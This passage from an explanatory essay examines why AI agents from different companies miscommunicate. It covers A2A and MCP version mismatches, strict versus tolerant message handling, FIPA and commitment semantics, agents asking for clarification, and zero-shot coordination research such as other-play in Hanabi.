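| **Buyer's agent sends with 0.3** | Works | Fails by default; works if the supplier turns on compatibility |
| **Buyer's agent sends with 1.0** | Works, because the new client translates its message into the old form | Works |

The buyer's agent fetches the supplier's new card, looks for the web address in the old place, doesn't find it and stops with an error before sending anything. The old client therefore never receives the error that A2A prescribes for an unsupported version. The supplier's records would show that somebody fetched the card and placed no order.

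To prevent the failure, the supplier must list both versions on its card and switch on a compatibility setting in the server. Neither is done by default, so a supplier that upgrades and changes nothing else locks out every customer still on version 0.3.

The number of failed pairings therefore depends on the order in which companies upgrade. If no supplier turns compatibility on, the share of pairings that fail equals the share of buyers on the old version times the share of suppliers on the new one. With half of each group upgraded, a quarter of pairings fail. If all the buyers upgrade first, none fail, but if all the suppliers upgrade first, every pairing fails until the buyers upgrade too. A single company can upgrade its own agents in the safe order, but nobody can arrange that for a whole market of buyers and suppliers.

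Stored copies are another source of mismatch. Google's Gemini Enterprise keeps its own copy of an agent's card, and Olejniczak points out that someone must update this copy after the agent's owner changes the original. Until then, the platform uses an outdated description of the agent.

His results probably show version skew at its mildest. Both sides used the same SDK in the same language, and the test agent only returned a greeting. It never opened a task, paused for a question or produced an artifact, so the test did not cover changes such as the new names for task states. Other SDKs may also offer less help with the transition. Quarkus, a Java project, published a list of breaking changes with the first trial release of the Java SDK for version 1.0, and its post on a later release describes separate modules for the old and new versions.

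MCP's July 2026 version was a similar break, since it removed the exchange that older clients start with. The maintainers froze the text ten weeks before the release so that developers could prepare, and the four Tier 1 SDKs supported the new version on release day. Rust had a beta version, and the Model Context Protocol release post mentions no other language. Smaller changes can also cause mismatches. The error code for a missing resource changed from -32002 to -32602, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate tells developers to update any client that looks for the old number. A client that isn't updated would still receive an error, but it might no longer recognise that the resource is missing.

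The maintainers say they do not intend such breaks to be the norm. A feature must now stay in the specification for at least twelve months after the maintainers mark it for removal. A2A has comparable rules, but several are only recommendations. For example, A2A SDKs SHOULD keep accepting old names for a time, so two SDKs could both follow the rules but accept old messages for different lengths of time.

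### Whether to accept a faulty message

A program that receives a message in an unexpected form can reject it or try to make sense of it. The traditional advice for internet protocols was to try to make sense of it. In his 1981 specification for TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, Jon Postel told implementers to "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others", as quoted in *The Robustness Principle*. The principle had appeared a year earlier, with the explanation that people might interpret even a careful specification in different ways.

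Tolerating a sender's mistakes can keep an order from failing. Suppose the buyer's agent ordering the 500 parts claims to use A2A 1.0 but still writes "user" where the new version requires "ROLE_USER". A strict sales agent rejects the order, while a tolerant one reads "user" as "ROLE_USER" and the manufacturer gets its parts.

Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue against this kind of tolerance in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, published as RFC 9413 by the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the design of internet standards. They agree that software should survive defects and attacks, but they object to programs that silently accept input the specification did not provide for, because the faults then accumulate.

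Because the tolerant sales agent accepts "user", the manufacturer's developers have no reason to correct it. A new supplier with a strict agent then loses the manufacturer's orders, and its quickest remedy is to accept the error too. Other buyers can now make the same mistake without noticing. Eventually, a developer who follows the written specification exactly will build a sales agent that fails with real customers, because the error has become an undocumented part of the standard.

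In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, the opening message of a connection can carry optional extensions in any order. Some widely used servers had a bug that closed the connection if the last extension was empty. Client developers had to learn of the bug and avoid putting an empty extension last.

Thomson and Schinazi conclude from cases like these that a protocol tends to settle into one of two stable conditions. If most existing programs are strict, a faulty new program fails at once and its developers fix it. If most are tolerant, faulty programs work, and every later program has to tolerate the same faults. They recommend strictness, with error messages that explain the fault to the sender, and regular revision of the specification wherever it proves unclear. Strictness works only if strict programs are common enough that a new program encounters one early.

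The usual objection to strictness is that it breaks working systems, as happened with A2A 1.0. Under version 0.3, the server let an agent send a quick message and then report progress on a task. Version 1.0 requires the agent to choose one pattern or the other, and the server raises an error if it mixes them. Ghumare calls this the most common break in real migrations. The error appears only when the agent handles a request, so a supplier could install the upgrade, see the program start normally and discover the problem with the first customer's order.

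Internet networks use a protocol called BGP to tell each other which addresses they can reach, and they pass on information from their neighbours, sometimes without checking it. The original standard required a network to reset its connection with a neighbour after one invalid update. Many operators ignored this rule and dropped only the affected route, so that one bad entry would not cut off everything else. The standard eventually adopted their practice and specified what to do for each kind of error.

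Thomson and Schinazi report the BGP case themselves and accept limits to their advice. It doesn't suit software that nobody can update, and shutting out faulty programs can split a protocol into rival camps, which may do more harm than the faults. The board's approval was "broad but not unanimous", because some engineers doubted that the guidance applied so widely. Thomson and Schinazi also give mixed advice on young protocols. They call the robustness principle best suited to the early phases of a design, but they warn that tolerance does the most damage in early implementations, since later ones have to accommodate their quirks. A2A and MCP are both at this early stage.

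The case for strictness about format looks stronger for agents than it was for older software. A language model can make some sense of almost any message, so an agent that passes raw input to its model is about as tolerant as a receiver can be. It will often guess correctly, and each correct guess hides a fault that a stricter supplier will run into later. Rejected orders may also be quicker to fix than they used to be. If the error message names the faulty field, the buyer's model may be able to correct the order and resend it within seconds, where a conventional program would have had to wait for a developer. This depends on the sales agent checking the format before its model interprets the order.

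Designers can avoid part of the dilemma by writing the tolerance into the specification, as BGP's designers eventually did. MCP's July 2026 version added a required field, `resultType`, that shows whether a result is final or a request for more input. Servers on older versions don't send it, so the Model Context Protocol change log instructs every client to treat their results as complete. A2A likewise treats a request with no version number as version 0.3. Programs that follow these rules all fill the gap in the same way. But such a rule can only affect programs written after it. The old A2A client that looks for a web address in a new card will keep failing until its owner upgrades it or the supplier supports both versions.

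## How a well-formed message can still be misunderstood

Suppose both companies have upgraded to A2A 1.0, and their agents reject any message that departs from the specification. The order for 500 parts can pass every check and still fail, because the checks cover only its form and the two companies may interpret the same words differently. Researchers tried to standardise meaning long before agents ran on language models, and their difficulties explain much of what today's protocols leave out.

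### A formal definition of "inform"

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), developed in a US defence research programme around 1990, was the first agent language that many projects shared. Each message began with a verb such as "tell" or "ask", which showed the receiver what the sender was doing with the content. The early definitions of these verbs were informal, so research groups developed their own dialects, and agents from different groups could not reliably interpret each other's messages.

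The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, tried to prevent such dialects by defining its verbs in logic. FIPA (2002) lists 22 types of message for its language, FIPA-ACL. Many of them build on "inform", which has this definition:

```
<i, inform(j, φ)>
  FP: B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
  RE: B_j φ
```

- `i` is the sender, `j` is the receiver and `φ` is the statement.
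- `FP` (feasibility precondition) is what must be true before the sender may send the message.
- `B_i φ` means that the sender believes the statement.
- `Bif_j φ` means that the receiver already believes the statement to be either true or false. `Uif_j φ` means that it leans one way without being sure.
- `RE` (rational effect) is what the sender wants to achieve, which is that the receiver believes the statement.

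An agent may inform another of a claim only if it believes the claim and doesn't think the other agent already has a view on it. The sender doesn't have to find out what the receiver knows. The definition also doesn't guarantee that the receiver will believe the claim, since the receiver may not trust the sender.

The rule against telling an agent what it already knows can make misunderstandings harder to catch. After a negotiation, a buyer often repeats the outcome: "So that's 500 parts at $10 each." People often discover a misunderstanding this way. But a purchasing agent that believes the seller has already agreed to these terms can't repeat them as an "inform", and it can't use FIPA's "confirm" because that requires the receiver to be unsure.

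### Beliefs that nobody can check

Suppose the sales agent informs the purchasing agent that 500 parts are available, when only 320 are free. The sales agent followed FIPA's definition if it believed the statement and violated the definition otherwise, but the message is the same in both cases.

In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh rejects defining messages by agents' beliefs and intentions for most multiagent systems, because nobody can determine these in a uniform way across independently built agents. This is a serious defect in a standard. When an exchange goes wrong, the companies involved need to know which agent broke the rules, and they cannot check whether an agent broke a rule about beliefs.

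They could try to inspect the program, but most programs have no list of beliefs, and two programs with identical lists could act on them differently. With a language model, the supplier could search the agent's memory for the stock figure or ask the model what it believed, but the answer would be another message that might not be sincere. The manufacturer couldn't do even that, because A2A lets each company keep its agent's internals private.

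FIPA's definition also assumes that senders are sincere. FIPA acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might have reasons not to be, for example to protect confidential information, and leaves such cases outside its scope.

### Promises in place of beliefs

Singh's alternative is to define messages by the public commitments they create. A commitment has four parts:

```
C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)
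```

The debtor owes the creditor the result once the condition is true. When the sales agent offers to hold the parts for an hour, it creates this commitment on the supplier's behalf:

```
C(supplier, manufacturer,
  manufacturer confirms within one hour,
  500 parts delivered by Friday)
```

If the manufacturer confirms after forty minutes, the supplier owes the parts. If the hour passes without a confirmation, the offer expires. Once committed, the supplier violates the commitment unless it delivers on time. An auditor could establish which of these happened from the messages and delivery records, whatever either agent believed. A statement of fact can work similarly, making the supplier answerable for its claim that 500 parts are available.

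Commitments would have helped with the order that lapsed because the buyer's agent treated an acceptance as final. The commitment's condition shows that a confirmation must follow and when it is due. A developer could also test an agent against such a rule without seeing its code.

In the course slides *Service-Oriented Computing*, Singh (2018) also argues against one fixed set of message types. Applications differ too much for the standard meanings to fit, so developers add further meanings without documenting them. A2A's "completed" is open to the same criticism, since one supplier may use it for booked orders and another for delivered ones. Singh proposes that each application define its own message types in terms of commitments. That gives a parts supplier exact rules, but somebody has to write them for every trade, and the companies in that trade have to adopt them.

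The commitment above still contains the words "delivered by Friday". An auditor can check whether the supplier kept it only if both companies agree on what those words mean.

### Shared vocabularies

FIPA-ACL relied on ontologies for the meaning of the words inside a message. An ontology is a published vocabulary that defines a subject's terms and the relations between them. In one of FIPA's own examples, an agent invites another to offer 50 boxes of plums for sale. The message's content amounts to "sell plum 50" and a price below 10. It doesn't specify the currency, the boxes, or whether 10 is the price of one box or all fifty. The message refers to an ontology called "fruit-market", which would have to supply these details.

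A receiver that doesn't recognise a message's ontology can reply "not-understood", the only message type that FIPA required every agent to support. This works when the receiver detects the problem, but an agent that reads 10 as dollars when the sender meant euros has no reason to send that reply.

If 20 companies each use their own terms, each of the 190 pairs of companies (20 × 19 / 2) may need its own translation. With a shared vocabulary, 20 translations are enough, because each company translates only between its own terms and the shared ones. But if some suppliers start delivering to parcel lockers, the group has to decide whether parts in a locker count as "delivered", and the word has two meanings until all 20 companies have updated their software.

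Yuan and colleagues say the older agent frameworks never spread widely partly because they were complex, fit poorly with modern web software, and relied on ontologies that took effort to maintain. Some newer protocols have returned to using formal vocabularies. The Eclipse Foundation's LMOS lets an agent link an action such as `book_flight` to a formal travel vocabulary. The Agent Interaction and Transaction Protocol standardises a few kinds of exchange instead of defining a universal vocabulary. A payment message, for example, must give the payee and the amount. A narrow vocabulary has fewer terms to maintain, but it doesn't help with anything outside its subject.

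### One deadline, two promises

The order for parts "by Friday" shows the uses and limits of these definitions. The manufacturer takes it to mean that the parts will arrive by Friday, while the supplier's agent takes it to mean that they will be dispatched by then.

| | Manufacturer's view | Supplier's view |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, order accepted | The supplier owes 500 parts at the factory by Friday | The supplier owes 500 parts on a lorry by Friday |
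| Friday, 4 p.m., lorry leaves | The parts are still due today | The supplier has kept its promise |
| Friday, 6 p.m. | The supplier has broken its promise, so the agent orders 500 parts elsewhere | Nothing is outstanding except payment |
| Tuesday, lorry arrives | The factory has 500 late parts and another 500 on order | The manufacturer owes the full price |

Both agents satisfied FIPA's definition of "inform" throughout. When the sales agent said the manufacturer would have its order by Friday, it believed this was true of the order as the agent understood it. Recording the promise as a commitment wouldn't have prevented the error either, because both companies would have recorded the same words. But it would have made the dispute easier to settle, since the companies could see that they disagreed about the promised result, not about whether the supplier had made a promise.

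A more precise field would have prevented the problem. The purchasing agent could have sent `"arriveBy": "2026-10-09T17:00:00+02:00"` with the factory's address. Traders have long used a small set of standard terms for the same purpose. Under Incoterms, the International Chamber of Commerce's rules for sales contracts, "FCA" (Free Carrier) means the seller has delivered once the carrier has the goods, and "DAP" (Delivered at Place) means the goods must reach the agreed destination. With either term beside the date, the sales agent would have known what had to happen by Friday. But a developer would add such a field only if they knew that "by Friday" was ambiguous.

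Nothing in the exchange looks like an error until Friday evening. Such silent failures seem to be common. In tests with *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for evaluating multi-agent systems, about 75% of failures were silent, meaning the system finished normally and returned a plausible but unusable answer. These failures had many causes besides misread messages, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents misunderstand each other.

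### A cancellation that crosses a completion notice

Two agents can also agree on every word and still end up with different views of what they owe each other. Suppose the companies have agreed that "completed" means shipped and that the manufacturer can cancel until then. On Wednesday, the following happens within two seconds:

1. At 10:00:00, the parts leave the warehouse. The sales agent marks the order as completed and sends a notice.
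2. At 10:00:01, the purchasing agent, which has not yet received the notice, cancels the order.
3. At 10:00:02, each agent receives the other's message.

If the purchasing agent treats a cancellation as effective once sent, its records show that the manufacturer owes nothing, while the supplier's show a debt of $5,000. Neither agent has misread a message, and each was right to send its own, given what it knew at the time.

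FIPA's "cancel" would not resolve this. The sender uses it only to tell the receiver that it no longer wants the action. To ask the receiver to stop, the sender must make a separate request, which FIPA notes the receiver is free to ignore. When sending "cancel", the sender should believe that the action is still planned or in progress, as the purchasing agent did.

A2A does better because the sales agent's record determines the task's status. The purchasing agent gets an error showing that its cancellation came too late to change the task, but the error doesn't establish who pays.

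The companies need a rule, written in advance, about which event determines whether a cancellation counts. For example, a cancellation could count if the supplier's system receives it before the carrier scans the parts, and otherwise the buyer would owe the full price. The purchasing agent must then treat its cancellation as pending until it receives a reply. No number of acknowledgements can make both agents certain that they agree, because the last one can always get lost, so it helps to settle the outcome using a single record.

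### What the 18 protocols provide

Yuan and colleagues checked how far current protocols help with problems like these. They rated each of the 18 protocols' support for nine features, three per layer, as explicit, partial, or little to none. The semantic layer's features are clarification (asking what a message means), context (keeping track of what both sides already know) and verification (checking that an action matches the request).

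Thirteen protocols have explicit support for message transport. In discussing support for clarification, the survey singles out A2A, Agora and PXP, and at least ten protocols get the lowest rating for this feature. MCP gets the lowest rating on all three semantic features. Support for context is much better than the survey's summary suggests, since eight protocols get the top rating and only two get the lowest.

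The survey is inconsistent about A2A. It makes the general claim that protocols lack a step for clarification, but it gives A2A the top rating for this feature and includes a diagram of two A2A agents settling the Springfield question. The rating is fair if it means that A2A gives agents a way to ask for clarification, but it doesn't show that they will use it.

The ratings come mainly from specifications and stated design goals, and the survey's authors warn against reading them as a ranking. The 18 protocols also serve different purposes. One is a mathematical model of robots that agree on shared coordinates, and another records how people use websites so that agents can repeat the steps. A clarifying question about an order would be of little use in either, so the totals are less informative than the ratings of individual protocols.

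PXP (Predict and Explain), a protocol designed for a person and a language model analysing data together, can reveal when the two sides reach the same answer for different reasons. Every message includes a prediction, an explanation and one of five tags. The receiver compares the prediction and explanation with its own, and must reply with the tag "ratify" if both match. Other tags show that it has revised its view, that it disagrees, or that it can accept neither the prediction nor the explanation. Both sides must therefore form a view of every question, which would be excessive for a routine stock check.

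### Agents that write their own protocol

Agora lets agents standardise their communication themselves. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* that natural language is flexible but requires a model to process every message. Their agents therefore use it for rare requests and switch to a structured format for frequent ones.

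The format comes from a protocol document, a plain-text description of what each message must contain. Two agents negotiate the document in natural language. Each can then have its model write a routine, an ordinary program that handles later messages without the model. Agora identifies the document by its hash, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if anyone alters it. Each message includes the hash and an address where the receiver can download the document. If a routine fails, the agents can return to natural language.

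In one demonstration, one agent managed bookings for guided tours in London and another provided weather forecasts. Negotiating a protocol and writing the routines cost $0.043 in model charges, while an exchange in natural language cost $0.020 on average, so the protocol paid for itself by the third exchange. In a larger demonstration, 100 agents handled 1,000 requests for $7.67, compared with $36.23 when they used natural language throughout. Negotiation accounted for only 6% of the $7.67.

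The savings depend on repetition. Marro and colleagues had some agents send far more requests than others, so a few routines could handle much of the traffic. A manufacturer that buys from each supplier once a year would save little. Each task also needed only one request and one reply, so no agent had to cancel an order or ask a question halfway through.

The transcript of the weather negotiation gives some indication of whether the agents understood each other, which the costs don't show. The tour agent asked for a "simple and unambiguous protocol", and the weather agent proposed a field for the predicted temperature "for that day" in degrees Celsius. Neither asked whether this meant the highest, lowest or average temperature, and the tour agent accepted the proposal as unambiguous. The final document doesn't specify which either, so one weather service could send the day's highest temperature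 and another the average, and both would comply.

A matching hash proves that two agents have the same document, but they can still interpret it differently. If the purchasing agent and the sales agent negotiated a field called `deliveryDate`, they could repeat the "by Friday" error in every order, with no model reading the later messages to catch it. But a routine makes the same mistake every time, so a developer could find the fault by comparing a few orders with the actual deliveries, then correct it permanently.

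### Whether agents ask

Language models seem to offer a simpler solution than an ontology, because they can ask what a message means. When a sales agent is unsure about "by Friday", asking would cost about two cents at Agora's 2024 prices. If there is a 1% chance that the agent has misread the deadline, and a late delivery would cost $2,000, the expected loss from not asking is $20, or a thousand times the cost of asking.

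The available measurements suggest that models rarely ask for clarification unprompted. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones fairly well, often in 60% to 80% of cases. But even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions when they had to answer them.

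The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Many of the models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, which inflates their success on the ambiguous ones. The prompt in the second test called for a direct answer, so a model had to depart from its instructions to ask a question. The models were also old by late 2026 standards, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest. The 5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a current sales agent would ask, especially if its instructions encouraged it to.

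Su and Cardie also found a result that may matter more for agents: the models asked for clarification even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages with a question. The passages seem to have signaled that the question had an answer, even when they didn't show which answer the user wanted. A sales agent normally has access to stock figures and past orders, which could make it more confident about "by Friday" even if they don't show what this manufacturer meant.

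*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should hold back from acting, reviews several earlier tests of agents that use tools. In one, agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. In another, ten models asked too few questions, and the problem got worse as the conversation went on. An order that takes 20 messages to negotiate may therefore be riskier than one that takes two.

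Researchers disagree about whether better instructions would solve the problem. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes the tendency to commit to one reading as hard to remove with prompting alone, and proposes training models with rewards for asking at the right time. Some of the earlier work that Su and Cardie review found that chat models often failed to ask unless the prompt told them to, which suggests that prompting can help more. Both could be true. An instruction to check whether a date refers to shipping or arrival would probably work, because its author has already identified the ambiguity, but a general instruction to ask when something is unclear still relies on the model to notice that it is.

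Asking more questions isn't a solution either. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied programming tasks with missing details, in which an agent could question a simulated user before starting. Performance often levelled off or declined as the agent asked more questions, and the burden on the user increased. An order for parts could raise dozens of questions for a sales agent, on matters such as packaging, part revisions and currency, most with obvious answers. The agent needs to pick the one or two questions whose answers could change what it does.

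There is less evidence on how often unasked questions cause failures between agents. Using the categories of the MAST failure taxonomy, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) puts failure to ask for clarification at 6.8% and all failures between agents at 32.3%. On these figures, unasked questions are a real but modest part of the problem, though the figures may understate it for separately built agents, which share fewer assumptions than agents set up by one team. Pitre and colleagues found more coordination failures when their debating models reached wrong answers, but they caution that their categories need testing on agents in open-ended, real-world use.

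Even when the sales agent asks, the reply comes from another agent. The purchasing agent may know only that its principal wrote "by Friday". It ought to check with the manufacturer, but it too may tend to guess. The sales agent would then receive a confident answer that nobody at the manufacturer had given. Both logs would contain a question and a clear reply, so the mistake would be harder to find than if the sales agent had not asked.

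*AgentAsk* (2025) proposes a separate module that checks messages when one agent hands work to another and asks for clarification where it detects a likely error, so the main agent doesn't have to interrupt its own work to question a request. But the module still has to recognise the error, and it is unlikely to flag "by Friday" if its model treats the phrase as unambiguous, as the sales agent does.

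The sales agent could instead restate every order in concrete terms before accepting it: "500 units of B-12, leaving our warehouse on Friday at 4 p.m. and reaching you on Tuesday." It can do this without noticing any ambiguity. The purchasing agent only has to compare "Tuesday" with what the manufacturer needs, which is easier than spotting two possible meanings in a familiar phrase. A2A can already carry such a restatement, with the task paused until the buyer replies, but the specification doesn't require one. The restatement has to include the detail the agents interpret differently. If the sales agent leaves out the arrival date, the purchasing agent will see "Friday" and accept.

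## Why separately trained agents learn incompatible habits

Restating an order can expose a misread date, but it won't reveal a habit that neither agent states. The buyer's agent that let an order lapse had an unstated habit of treating every acceptance as final. Nobody chose this habit. The agent learned it from its training partners, and another company's agent can learn the opposite habit in the same way. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in agents that learn cooperative games, where the score measures how much worse agents do when they haven't trained together.

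These agents use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that selects an action from everything the agent has observed so far. Agents usually train by self-play, practising with copies of themselves or with fixed training partners. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) explains why it works less well for cooperation. In a two-player contest, all optimal policies are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which one training finds. But suppose two robots are about to collide. Self-play teaches each robot either to swerve left or to swerve right, and which one it learns is random, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time.

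### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a game with ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

In self-play, the two copies soon match by chance on one of the better levers, say lever 4. The reward makes both more likely to pull it again, until they settle on it and earn 1.0 in every game. Another company's agents may settle on lever 7 in the same way. When agents from separate training runs meet, they match one time in nine, so they earn 0.11 on average.

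Suppose two agents each choose one of ten levers and are paid only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. For agents trained separately, the 0.9 lever is the safe choice because it is the only one that both can single out. Guessing among the other nine would earn them about 0.11 on average, so the unique lever would be better even if it paid just 0.12. Self-play doesn't choose it, because agents that train together can learn to pick the same one of the other nine levers and earn more.

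If both players could see numbers on the levers, they could solve the game with a one-sentence standard: "Pull the lowest-numbered lever that pays 1.0." Hu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the players share no labels, so their game represents the situations that no standard has covered.

They call the general problem zero-shot coordination. The aim is to train agents that can work with an unfamiliar partner at their first meeting, without having practised together. Researchers compare two scores for this:

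```
self-play(A)     = J(A¹, A²)
cross-play(A, B) = ½ [ J(A¹, B²) + J(B¹, A²) ]
```

`J` is the average total reward in a game. `A¹` is the first player's policy from training run A, and `B²` is the second player's policy from run B. The cross-play score is the average over both pairings, with the first player taken from run A and the second from run B, and then the reverse. In the lever game, agents trained by self-play score 1.0 in self-play but 0.11 in cross-play. The gap measures how much of their success depends on private conventions.

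### Practising with a relabelled partner

Hu and colleagues propose a training method called other-play, which has this objective:

```
π* = argmax_π  E_{φ ∼ Φ} [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]
```

- `π` is a policy for the whole team, and `π¹` and `π²` are the parts for the first and second player.
- `Φ` is the set of the task's symmetries. A symmetry is a way of swapping labels that leaves the task unchanged, such as exchanging two levers that both pay 1.0.
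- `φ` is one of these symmetries, and `φ(π²)` is the second player's policy after the swap. If the policy was to pull lever 4 and `φ` exchanges levers 4 and 7, the second player now pulls lever 7.
- `J` is the average reward that the first player and the relabelled second player earn together.
- `E_{φ ∼ Φ}` takes the average over all the symmetries, each equally likely.
- `argmax_π` picks the policy for which this average is highest, and `π*` is the result.

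A policy of always pulling lever 4 scores 0.11. The symmetries map lever 4 to each of the nine better levers equally often, so the two players match one time in nine. No other lever pays 0.9, so every symmetry leaves that lever in place, and always pulling it scores 0.9, the best available.

The training program shuffles the labels separately for each player at the start of every game. A habit that depends on a particular label then fails in most games, so training doesn't reinforce it. The two robots would learn to slow down, since that works whichever way the other robot swerves.

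The buyer's agent in the lapsed order had a similar safe choice. It could have sent a confirmation after every acceptance, which takes one extra message and works with both kinds of supplier, as long as suppliers that don't need the confirmation ignore it. But if the agent trained only with partners that treat an acceptance as final, the extra message would have looked like a waste.

### Private codes in Hanabi

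The main test for these methods is Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand, but hints are limited, and three wrong plays end the game. Good teams therefore give their hints extra meanings. For example, a hint about blue could mean "play your first card". The colours are interchangeable, which gives the game 120 symmetries.

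Hu and colleagues started with a strong self-play method called the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). They tried it with and without other-play, and with and without an extra task of predicting whether the agent's own cards were playable. For each combination, they trained 12 agents with different network designs and random starting points, and had each pair play 10,000 games.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
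|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four kinds of agent played almost perfectly with their training partners, but SAD agents from different runs scored less than 3 points together. In one pair, the first agent hinted at one colour to mean "discard your first card", and the second took it to mean "play your second card". Training with other-play raised the score between agents from different runs by almost 13 points and barely lowered their score with training partners.

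The prediction task alone helped slightly more than other-play did, although it has nothing to do with symmetries. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on what a hint literally reveals. Colour codes are therefore only part of the problem. Other-play also doesn't remove all private codes. One agent it produced used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't affect this code, because every colour means the same thing.

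Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a published self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. With the same deck, the other-play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons and worse in three. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but that score was a poor guide to how it would do with people.

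### What the designers have to agree on

A2A standardises messages, while other-play would standardise the learning rule, the procedure that turns a task into a policy. Hu and colleagues imagine several companies building self-driving cars that will meet in traffic. The companies can't agree on what to do in every situation, since some are unforeseen, but they can agree in advance on how to train the cars. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) find similar failures in language-model agents and propose a written set of general coordination principles to serve the same purpose as an agreed learning rule.

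Such an agreement could cover habits that no specification mentions, but it would be harder to enforce than a message format. A supplier can check whether an order follows A2A but can't tell from the order how the buyer's builders trained their agent.

Even designers who all use other-play can end up with incompatible agents. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a game of two levers and two rounds, in which the players gain a point if they match and lose one if they don't. After the first round, each player sees what the other chose. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so both players choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they have to guess again.

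Repeating and switching both earn half a point per game on average, and they score equally under other-play. But if one designer's agent repeats and the other's switches, the pair fails to match in the second round whenever it matched in the first, and it loses half a point per game on average. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, training with other-play produced the two policies about equally often.

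They fix this with a tie-breaking rule, which they prove is optimal when the players share no labels. Each designer trains several policies, scores them with the same randomly generated function, and keeps the highest-scoring one. They still find this solution unsatisfactory, because the designers must first agree on an arbitrary function, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without such agreements. They would prefer designers to share only high-level ideas and no code, parameters or random numbers, although they admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

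The tie-breaking rule looks better from a standards body's point of view. Standards often settle arbitrary choices, such as the name of a field, and a specification could also include the scoring function. Treutlein and colleagues accept that this could work where a central authority can recommend one function to everyone.

It is less clear how much else the specification would have to standardize. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) created 22 versions of other-play that differed in technical details such as the number of network layers. They discarded 11 whose agents played badly even with their own training partners. In Yokai, another cooperative game, agents from the remaining versions averaged 4.85 with agents from other versions and 4.89 with separately trained agents from their own version. The difference is well within the margin of error.

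This is encouraging given the large differences between MCP's SDKs. But one team wrote all the versions, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when two companies interpret the same description differently. All the versions also used the same learning algorithm.

How much other-play helps seems to depend heavily on the algorithm it is combined with. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025), it raised the Hanabi cross-play score only from 4.02 to 8.61 when combined with a different algorithm. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), the score fell with each of the three algorithms tested. With SAD, which Hu and colleagues had also used, it fell from 14.12 to 11.35. The other two declines were small enough to be due to chance. Yu and colleagues gave every method the same amount of training,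 but agents may need longer to learn to play with relabelled partners. Companies that agreed only to use other-play could not count on the 22 points that Hu and colleagues achieved.

### When nobody knows the symmetries

Other-play needs a list of the task's symmetries. The list is easy to write for Hanabi, but nobody could list every pair of interchangeable habits in the parts trade. Finding symmetries automatically is also computationally hard in large tasks.

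*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to train agents in levels. The level 0 agent makes random legal moves. The level 1 agent learns the best response to level 0, the level 2 agent learns the best response to level 1, and so on up to level 5. Random moves carry no hidden message, so the level 1 agent has to rely on what the game itself reveals. If all designers start from the same random player, they should in principle arrive at compatible agents.

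This worked only moderately well at first, when Cui and colleagues trained one level at a time, because each agent learned private codes with the finished agent below it. The level 5 agents lost all their lives in 0.4% of games with their own level 4 partner, but in about 20% of games with level 4 agents from other runs. Training all the levels at once reduced the rate with agents from other runs to 0.6%, because each agent's partner kept changing during training and private codes had little chance to form. In a further version, the final agent learned to play with agents from every level.

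The table compares cross-play scores for these methods and for off-belief learning, in which agents interpret a partner's past moves as if they had been random. The last two columns show how the agents did with two bots from outside their own method, one that signals through colour hints and one that imitates human players.

| Method | What it needs | Cross-play | With colour bot | With imitation of humans |
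|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | List of symmetries | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning | Access to the game simulator | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.00 |
| Ladder, one level at a time | Neither | 17.17 | 14.80 | 13.03 |
| Ladder, all levels at once | Neither | 22.14 | 17.21 | 15.86 |
| Ladder, with final agent trained on all levels | Neither | 23.29 | 17.62 | 16.59 |

Muglich and colleagues keep other-play but have the agents learn the symmetries from experience. Their method looks for relabellings that turn one successful policy into an equally successful one, even if the two policies earn the reward in different ways. In Hanabi, 11 learned relabellings raised the cross-play score to 21.64, compared with 8.61 for the full list of 120 colour swaps under the same learning algorithm.

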